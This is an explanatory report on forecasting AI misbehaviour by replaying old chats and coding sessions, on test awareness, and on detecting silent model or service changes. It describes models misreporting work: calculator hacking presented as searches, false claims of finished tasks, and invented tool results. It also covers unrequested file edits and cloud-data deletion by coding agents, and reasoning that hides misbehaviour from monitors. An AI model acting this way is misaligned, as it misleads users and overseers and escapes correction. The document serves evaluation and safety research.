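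$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The two errors can cancel. If the old conversations halve the estimated rate and the replay environment doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

Most of the worst errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this. Removing personal details from the conversations may also distort the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that this step may have made the grader flag false information where there was none.

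The factor of 2.5 is also a rough upper limit on how much another model's writing disturbs a replay. GPT-5.2's conversations contain its own responses, which GPT-5.4 may recognise as foreign, and requests that GPT-5.4's users might not make. Unless these two effects offset each other, neither changed any rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and their users probably wanted similar things, so the limit could be much higher for a model from another company or one with new abilities.

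### Calculator hacking

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. For example, a model asked for the total cost of a trip might type the sum into the browser tool and present the result as something it had looked up. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1.

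It is also the best evidence that replays can expose new problems. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release, although GPT-5 hadn't done it in those conversations. The behaviour was relatively common in GPT-5.1, however, so this single success doesn't show how well the search would find rarer problems. (OpenAI could also draw it out of GPT-5.1 with public chats from 2023 and 2024.)

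For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall sixfold from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it tripled.

If the old conversations contributed at most a factor of 2.5 to this error, the environment contributed at least a factor of eight ($35.2/1.7/2.5 \approx 8.3$). The true split may be hard to determine, because if the replay's browser tool suppressed calculator hacking, there would be few cases to compare with either old or new conversations. Comparing the two would then reveal little about how much the conversations mattered.

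This affects later results too. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported no calculator hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, answered GPT-5.5's conversations. OpenAI had improved the replay by then, so the behaviour may really have disappeared. The result would be more convincing if the same replay had reproduced calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

### Which weeks to sample

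For each older model, Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a period of four to 14 weeks. GPT-5.2's conversations, for instance, came from 11 December to 31 January, while the GPT-5.4 results came from 12 to 26 March. A long period covers more kinds of requests and evens out seasonal patterns such as school holidays, but the newest conversations are probably most like the ones the new model will receive.

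The researchers later compared rates from week to week and found evidence in favour of using newer conversations. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more between weeks with the same model than between one model and the next. The change between models was larger only among the behaviours that varied most.

Some of the weekly variation must be chance. A sample of 200,000 conversations spread over the seven weeks used for GPT-5.2 gives fewer than 30,000 a week. A behaviour that occurs 5 times per 100,000 conversations would appear only once or twice in a week, so its measured rate could easily double or fall to zero.

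OpenAI also updated the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, and made other adjustments while the models were in use. If an update made a model more cautious, its misbehaviour rate would fall even if users' requests stayed the same. In that case, sampling newer conversations wouldn't improve the forecast, but giving the candidate model the newest system prompt might improve it. The researchers conclude only that newer conversations may reduce the error, and they have not yet reported a forecast that tests this.

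### Forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, using GPT-5.4's conversations. It warned that the method was experimental and that some estimates had significant biases. Nobody has been able to measure how accurate the forecasts were, because by July OpenAI had changed its replay software so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with them. Running the old version of the software once more after the release would probably have solved the problem. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future.

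For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported changes between a GPT-5.5 replay and a GPT-5.6 Sol replay, for the same reason that directions are easier to predict than rates. It also replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations to measure the environment's error. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for harmful content were small enough to be due to chance, but several for misaligned behaviour were not.

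OpenAI forecast about the same amount of harmful content overall. It predicted that sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, while bad responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40% and false claims of finished work by about 30%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many behaviours. On average, up to one in ten behaviours with no real change would pass this test, so one or two of the reported changes may not be real.

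### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one run to edit files, run programs and contact other services. Many of those files, programs and services will have changed since the recording, and restoring them all is often impractical. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

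Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the runs, and the new candidate was GPT-5.5.

The simulator had four aids. The first was the original run, which let it repeat a recorded answer when the candidate made the same tool call and invent a plausible one when the call was similar. Using the original run also preserved temporary faults, such as a service failing to respond, which often lead agents to misbehave. The second was a copy of the code from the time of the run, where the simulator could execute the candidate's commands and return the real output. The third was a searchable database of tool calls and answers from other conversations, which showed what a tool's answers normally look like. The fourth was read-only access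 to network services, which let the simulator look things up without changing them.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a second GPT-5.4 model, the *discriminator*, the beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The discriminator chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation used no aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

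A score near 50% means only that this discriminator couldn't tell the difference. The researchers had improved the simulator and the discriminator in turn over eight rounds, but a different model might detect other flaws. OpenAI reported that simulated endings won 42% of the time in later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator. The newer discriminator may be better at this task, or the newer candidate may make calls that are harder to simulate. The recorded answers help less when the candidate takes different steps from the old model.

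The rates of misbehaviour are more direct evidence. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding runs with simulated tools, the rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. But the sample included only runs whose code the researchers could restore completely, so the simulation may work less well for runs that depend more on outside systems.

OpenAI grades misbehaviour in these runs on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In the first replay of this kind, OpenAI found a level-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In the next, GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. The replay of ordinary ChatGPT conversations had predicted fewer false claims of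 finished work for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a forecast of better behaviour in chat doesn't mean that the coding agent will also behave better.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 replayed coding tasks. Astra's runs received 34 level 3 flags, compared with 73 for Sol's. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But the monitor that assigns the flags relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Part of the drop in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

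### Whether models notice the replay

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 by comparing its real conversations, replays of those conversations and several ordinary tests. A separate GPT-5.2 model judged whether each conversation was a test. Monitors also searched the tested model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any mention of how people oversee or grade it.

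| Measure | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The ordinary tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`. False alarms in real use came largely from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for homework help. By these measures, replayed chats are much more natural than ordinary tests.

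In this experiment, however, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A candidate model normally continues its predecessor's conversations, and might notice from the other model's writing that something is unusual.

The replayed coding tasks were less natural. OpenAI found signs of test awareness in the model's reasoning in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so some of the difference may reflect the models rather than the replay. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognised the test, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

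OpenAI considers the discriminator's results more informative here. The discriminator chose simulated endings over real ones 42.6% of the time, so the simulated endings were fairly hard to identify. But the discriminator was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra might detect things that Sol misses.

### Rare failures and new abilities

A replay can only find failures that occur in the conversations it uses. A failure that occurs once in ten million responses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and OpenAI would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting the estimate afterwards, much as importance weights correct for a biased log.

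The search for new behaviours in real use has a similar limit. The researchers assumed it would find anything that appeared at least ten times among GPT-5.4's 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search found nothing new, which is evidence against new behaviours that are at least this common. It could have missed anything rarer, or a common behaviour that the software doesn't recognise as a problem.

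Comparing forecasts with real use also can't reveal a mistake the grader makes in both. For most kinds of dishonesty, the grader reads the model's reasoning to find out what it knew. If a future model deceives users and its reasoning doesn't show this, the grader will miss it both before and after the release, and the forecast will look accurate.

Larger samples of old conversations don't help developers test abilities that the old model lacked. Suppose OpenAI gives a new model access to users' bank accounts. Nobody asked the old model to make a payment, so even a hundred million old conversations wouldn't show whether the new one pays the right person. Developers need tests written for the new ability, or a limited release to real users.

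## Chats two to three years old replayed with new models: WildChat

OpenAI based its forecasts on private conversations at most a few months old. Outside researchers have to use public chats, such as WildChat, a large collection from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI also replayed the WildChat conversations with its recent models and compared the results with the models' behaviour in real use. This is a rare measurement of how well old prompts predict what new models do.

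### What WildChat contains

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account but had to agree to have their chats published. From April 2023 to the end of April 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

About 59% of the chats consist of a single question and answer. In a sample, 62% of users wanted help with writing and 7% wanted code. *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for browsing such collections, describes a cluster of requests for prompts to use with Midjourney, an image generator. OpenAI's content filter flagged 6% of user messages, mostly as sexual. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted these messages and that many users worked in IT.

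### The comparison with real use

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, randomly sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They regenerated the last answer in each with five OpenAI models: o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A GPT-5 grader labelled the new answers for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared each model's rates of misbehaviour with its rates in real ChatGPT use, estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

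Forecasts from the old chats were worse than those from recent ChatGPT conversations, but usually not wildly wrong. For three of these models, Williams and colleagues report that rates from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for rates from the recent conversations. If a model invents tool results in 10 of every 100,000 real responses, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of either 24.4 or 4.1 per 100,000, and an error of 1.75 means 17.5 or 5.7.

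Some individual errors were much larger. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. For a real rate of 10, that range runs from 0.9 to 110. Such forecasts can separate common failures from very rare ones, but they can't reliably show that a new model has doubled a failure's rate.

The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, where 1 means the points lie on a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. As with the forecasts from recent chats, part of this correlation is easy to achieve.

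A harder test is whether WildChat can tell the models apart. For each behaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models once by their WildChat rates and once by their real rates. They compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. The average over 18 behaviours was 0.57. With five models, swapping the first and third gives 0.6, so the average agreement was about that good. In the three-model analysis by Williams and colleagues, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, when guessing would get 50%.

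The old chats could also reveal a new failure. In the replays, GPT-5.1 misused its web browser ("calculator hacking") about as often as in real use, although the original chatbots only exchanged text.

### Why the two publications differ

The paper by Williams and colleagues and the post by Sheahan and Carroll cover different models and slightly different lists of behaviours. Only the post includes biological risks, for example. The differences are largest for dishonesty and similar failures, which both call misalignment.

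| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Mean error for misalignment | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Mean error when the grader can't see the model's reasoning | 3.1 | 4.0 |

If both publications took a simple average over models, the error for o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged about 5.3. These are the two oldest of the five models, so their users were closest in time to WildChat's. If the age of the chats were the main cause of error, these two models should have had the smallest errors. This is only rough evidence, because the lists of behaviours also differ.

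The last row matters to outside researchers because they usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error only slightly but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

### Failures close to agent work

Sheahan and Carroll regard six of the behaviours as most relevant to agents: falsely claiming to have finished a task, promising to work in the background, making up facts, misreporting tool results, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that "raw multiplicative errors" were about 37 times larger for these six than for the other 13.

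This can't be the same average as the 3.6 in the table. A multiplicative error is never below 1, and all six behaviours are among the eight that average 3.6. Their own average can therefore be at most

$$\frac{8 \times 3.6 - 2}{6} \approx 4.5,$$

which is far less than 37 times anything. Sheahan and Carroll don't define "raw". A few forecasts near zero could have produced the figure, since a forecast of 0.1 for a real rate of 100 is an error of 1,000.

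They also found that the six did significantly worse on a score that favours common behaviours, like the preregistered one for GPT-5.4. In GPT-5.4's real use, the six were on average about six times as common as the others. WildChat is probably worse at predicting these failures, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The old chats give models few opportunities for such failures. A model can misreport a tool's result only if it has reason to use a tool, and it is unlikely to abandon a long task if users don't assign one. About 67% of the sampled chats have two user messages or fewer, and in 3% the user sends only a greeting. The new models evidently had a browser during the replay, because calculator hacking couldn't have appeared without one, but people talking to a text-only chatbot in 2023 had little reason to ask for anything that needed a browser.

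The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are much less common than in Codex. This test didn't cover Codex, and WildChat may be an even poorer guide to it.

### How much of the error comes from age

WildChat differs from recent ChatGPT traffic in more than its age.

| | WildChat | OpenAI's recent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 2023 to April 2024 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
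| Users | Anonymous visitors to Hugging Face | ChatGPT users who share their data with OpenAI |
| Interface | A text box with a "Run" button | ChatGPT, with tools such as a web browser |
| Author of earlier answers | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | A GPT-5-series model |

Let $r(W_{23})$ be a new model's misbehaviour rate on WildChat's 2023 conversations, and let $r(C_{23})$ and $r(C_{26})$ be its rates on ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2026. Then

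$$\frac{r(W_{23})}{r(C_{26})} = \frac{r(W_{23})}{r(C_{23})} \times \frac{r(C_{23})}{r(C_{26})}.$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of the source, and the second is the effect of age. OpenAI's test measures only their product, so an opposite effect of the source could hide an effect of age.

The source of the chats can greatly affect the results. Zhao and colleagues ran the same content filter on WildChat and two other public collections of real chats. It flagged 6% of user messages in WildChat, 3.1% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which other researchers published at about the same time, and only 0.2% in ShareGPT. A replay of ShareGPT would probably give a much lower rate of sexual content than a replay of WildChat, and the age of the chats would explain little of the difference.

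A few users can also have a large effect. One prompt for getting chatbots to write erotica appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from 211 users. If each copy was in a separate conversation, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 375 of them. If a new model complied with 5% of those, this one prompt would add 19 cases per 100,000 conversations, compared with GPT-5.4's rate of 110 for all sexual content in real use. The age of the chats also matters here, because people wrote such prompts to get around the safeguards of 2023, and newer tricks are missing.

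OpenAI could isolate the effect of age by having one model answer ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and from 2026, using the same replay software and account types. In the closest existing comparison, GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations and its own, which are only a few months apart.

Outside researchers could try something similar with WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of the dataset that includes later conversations. They would have one new model answer only the first message of each chat, so that differences between the old chatbots' answers couldn't affect the result. However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes, found huge spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic in the later data and used only chats from before September 2024. That cutoff leaves less than a year and a half of chats to compare, and the mix of users may have changed in that time.

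### A ranking of 15 models

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare four developers, collecting answers to 10,000 of its prompts from 15 of their models. GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of behaviours.

They compared the ranking with results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. In a Petri audit, one model invents a scenario and tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and another model scores the conversation. The results came from a chart in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike calls such audits the best available measure of alignment, though "very imperfect". One weakness is that they often look artificial. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites an experiment in which models rated 95% of Petri audits as less realistic than matching transcripts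 from real use.

Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. The rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. With no ties, one model's rank differed by two places between the rankings, and two other models' ranks differed by one. Some of the chart's points had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to identify the models.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well in high-stakes situations, in which case WildChat would be informative about both. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as making things up or agreeing to requests too readily, and the agreement would then be weak evidence about deception or resistance to oversight. They don't know which explanation is right. Comparing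 WildChat's ranking with Petri's scores for resistance to oversight alone would help to decide.

Release dates may also explain some of the agreement. According to Leike, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025. Any two measures that improve with newer models will produce similar rankings, even if they measure different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative.

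The judge is also a concern because it is an OpenAI model, so it may share OpenAI's views on good behaviour and favour the company's other models. Sheahan and Carroll hid the models' names and repeated the grading with o3, which reversed only five of 105 pairs. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could have the same bias. The agreement with Anthropic's results is better evidence against strong favouritism, at least for the 11 shared models.

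### Newer logs of agents at work

No other developer seems to have published a comparison of WildChat with its own usage. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how outside researchers tried their questions on WildChat and revised them before Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 Claude conversations per group. This more modest use doesn't require the old chats to resemble current ones closely.

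Newer public logs contain the tool use that WildChat lacks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions with 2 million tool calls from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 635,886 sessions from public projects on GitHub, dating from May 2025 to September 2026. It required no sign-up and includes failed sessions, but nearly all of its data comes from one agent, GitHub's Copilot.

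Logs of coding agents may go out of date faster than chats. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% within eight months. Some of the increase may come from new participants, since the collection was growing quickly.

Agent logs are also harder to replay. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from recorded coding sessions, kept only 109 of 11,260 sessions as tasks that run, though its filters removed some for other reasons, such as having only one user message. If the new agent takes a different path from the recorded one, something has to stand in for the user. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) found that simulated users sometimes asked for work the real user never wanted, or stayed silent where the real user had corrected the agent.

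In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 SWE-chat sessions partway through and had three new models continue them. Another model played both the user and the tools, so they didn't have to rebuild the original systems. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, but Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, about twice as often as the next model.

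The continuations looked realistic. A judge model picked them over other real sessions as the more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for Petri audits invented from scratch. But Lim and Neo steered each session towards a particular temptation, and the earlier turns came from Claude, which wasn't one of the tested models. The 31% therefore isn't a forecast of how often Kimi K3 does this in ordinary use. A forecast would need unsteered replays and a check against private usage data, as OpenAI did for WildChat.

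## Telling a changed model from a changed service or grader

A new test run can score worse than an old recording because the model has become worse, because the company hosting it changed its software or settings, or because the tester switched to a stricter grader. Even when the model has changed, a lower score may not mean it has lost an ability, as a dispute about GPT-4 showed in 2023.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

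In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. In one test, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that, in the first version of the paper, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June.

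Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would therefore get full marks without doing any mathematics. They tried 500 composite numbers with no factors below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The models seemed to be guessing, and their usual guess had changed from "prime" to "composite".

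Chen and colleagues then added 500 random composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. On the full set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. These composites were much easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, since about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. The March version may have done a little more than check the last digit, but it also made mistakes such as writing that 4,323 isn't divisible by 3.

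The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so its score depended almost entirely on how many of them were prime.

| Numbers in the test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 (estimate) | 73% | 89% |

The last row assumes that accuracy on the primes was the same in both versions of the paper. Only 11% of the whole numbers in this range are prime, so the June version would have scored higher than the March version. Neither result would be good evidence of mathematical ability.

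Another test in the revised paper separates ability from behaviour better. A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, and the models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. When told to think step by step, the March version of GPT-4 scored 83.6% and the June version 35.2%. Without that instruction, they scored 27.0% and 32.0%. The March version did well only when it wrote out its steps, and the June version usually gave a bare answer despite the instruction. A different prompt might have restored the old accuracy, but an application that kept the old prompt would still have become much worse.

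### Code that failed because of its formatting

Chen and colleagues also asked both versions to solve 50 easy programming problems. An online judge accepted 52% of the March version's solutions and 10% of the June version's. The June version put formatting marks around its code (three quotation marks and the word "python"), which made the submissions invalid. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 52% of the March solutions and 70% of the June solutions passed.

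Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that the original check never tested whether the code was correct. With the marks removed, there is no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. It may have improved, but the rise from 52% to 70% is only nine problems out of 50, which could be chance. The formatting did change, though, and a program that passed GPT-4's answers straight to a Python interpreter would have stopped working in June.

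Format also affected other results. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the share of answers that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalised the first letter. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March version had found at least some of the right answers, but the agent software couldn't parse them because they weren't in the expected format.

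The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed a lot in three months, but only weak evidence that its abilities declined. Random variation can't explain the size of these changes. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, while repeating the survey with the same version changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

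OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions as different models, so the researchers at least knew that the model had changed. Often, though, the name stays the same. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point such a name at a newer model, so researchers can't tell from the name alone what caused the reversal.

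### The same model behind a changed service

Users can also get worse answers when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic has published accounts of two such periods. In both, users complained for weeks before the company found the causes.

| What changed | When | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| A routing error involving the context window (how much text a model can take in) | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Sonnet 4 |
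| Wrongly configured servers, which corrupted some output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 |
| A compiler bug in the step that selects the most probable tokens | Almost two weeks in August and September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, possibly others |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
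| A new line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The 2025 faults were in the software and servers that run the models. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that the routing error affected a small percentage of requests at first and more from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different types of hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

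A fault that affects few requests has little effect on an average score. Suppose the refund agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, but only 60% of the time on affected requests. If 16% of requests are affected, its overall success rate falls by

$$0.16 \times 20 = 3.2 \text{ percentage points},$$

which a test would need thousands of runs to detect reliably. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, and more of them.

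The 2026 changes were in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why tests didn't prevent them, and the reasons vary by change.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort on purpose. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company thought this was a good trade. Users disagreed, and it restored the old setting after about a month. The tests couldn't measure how much users would mind the worse results.

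The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when the user came back, but it also did so on every later turn, and the model lost the record of why it had made earlier changes. An automated test that runs without a break would never trigger the bug. It got past code reviews, several kinds of automated test and employees' own use, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

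Anthropic tested the new line in the system prompt for several weeks and saw no regression. It found the problem only after users complained, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic employees had been using different builds of Claude Code from the public one. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public build, and plans to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes the prompt.

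### What a stored request can show

Each of the three 2026 changes affected part of what Claude Code sent to the model, either the effort setting, the earlier reasoning or the system prompt. A developer who had stored complete requests could have compared one from February with one from April and seen the differences. In a trace with only the user's messages and the model's answers, the model would have seemed to get worse. Complete requests wouldn't have revealed the 2025 faults, because those arose after the requests reached Anthropic.

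A tester can also run the same tasks both in Claude Code and directly through Anthropic's API. The problems in spring 2026 didn't affect developers who called the models directly through the API. If a model's score falls only in Claude Code, the cause is probably in Claude Code itself. If both scores fall, the cause is probably in the model or the servers.

To compare two models, a tester should run the old one again alongside the new one. Suppose a refund agent succeeded on 80% of tasks with the old model in January, and succeeds on 74% with the new model in June. If the old model, with the same prompt and tools, also gets only 75% in June, the new model did not cause most of the drop. OpenAI compared replays of both models for the same reason when it tested GPT-5.6. Testers can't run this check once a provider has withdrawn the old model.

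Archived sessions can show that an agent's behavior has changed without showing why. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. She found that the agent had shifted from reading code before editing it to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Less reasoning effort and a faulty memory would look similar to users. But her sessions couldn't separate these causes, and part of the shift could have come from changes in the work she gave the agent.

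Anthropic also tested a possible defence by running its automated code reviewer on the archived code changes that had introduced the deletion bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about.

### Detecting silent changes from outside

Testers can monitor a hosted model without running a full benchmark. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers repeat the request and take averages. If $\bar a_i$ is the average for token $i$ in the old sample and $\bar b_i$ the average in the new one, the difference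 between the samples is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. For example, if the averages for two tokens move from −0.5 and −2.0 to −0.7 and −1.6, then $S = (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3$.

To test whether chance could produce such a difference, the researchers pool the two samples, split the pool at random many times and calculate $S$ for each split. If random splits rarely give a value as large as the one from the original samples, the model or its service has probably changed.

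Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The method had an AUROC of 0.915 (0.5 is random guessing), compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. That difference could be due to chance, but hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the single letter and $332 with the algebra questions. The method could also detect a single additional step of training.

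The researchers then checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. All but three were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same, and none were in the 19 OpenAI models. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, so most of these detections remain unconfirmed.

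Only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the output text. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most probable reply. The serving software divides each token's score by the temperature before it calculates the probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies small differences. At a temperature of 0.01, raising one tied token's score by 0.05 relative to the other increases its probability from 50% to 99.3%. If the scores had started 1 apart, the same shift would have had no visible effect.

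The researchers find border inputs by sending short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get different replies. They sample each one 50 times for reference, then regularly check five of them with three requests each. When nothing has changed, a border input with two equally likely replies still gets the same reply three times in a row 25% of the time, so one prompt isn't enough. The chance that all five do so is about 0.1%.

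This method had an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that also used only output text reached 0.88 but cost $67. The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 hosted models. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 models for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public change log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

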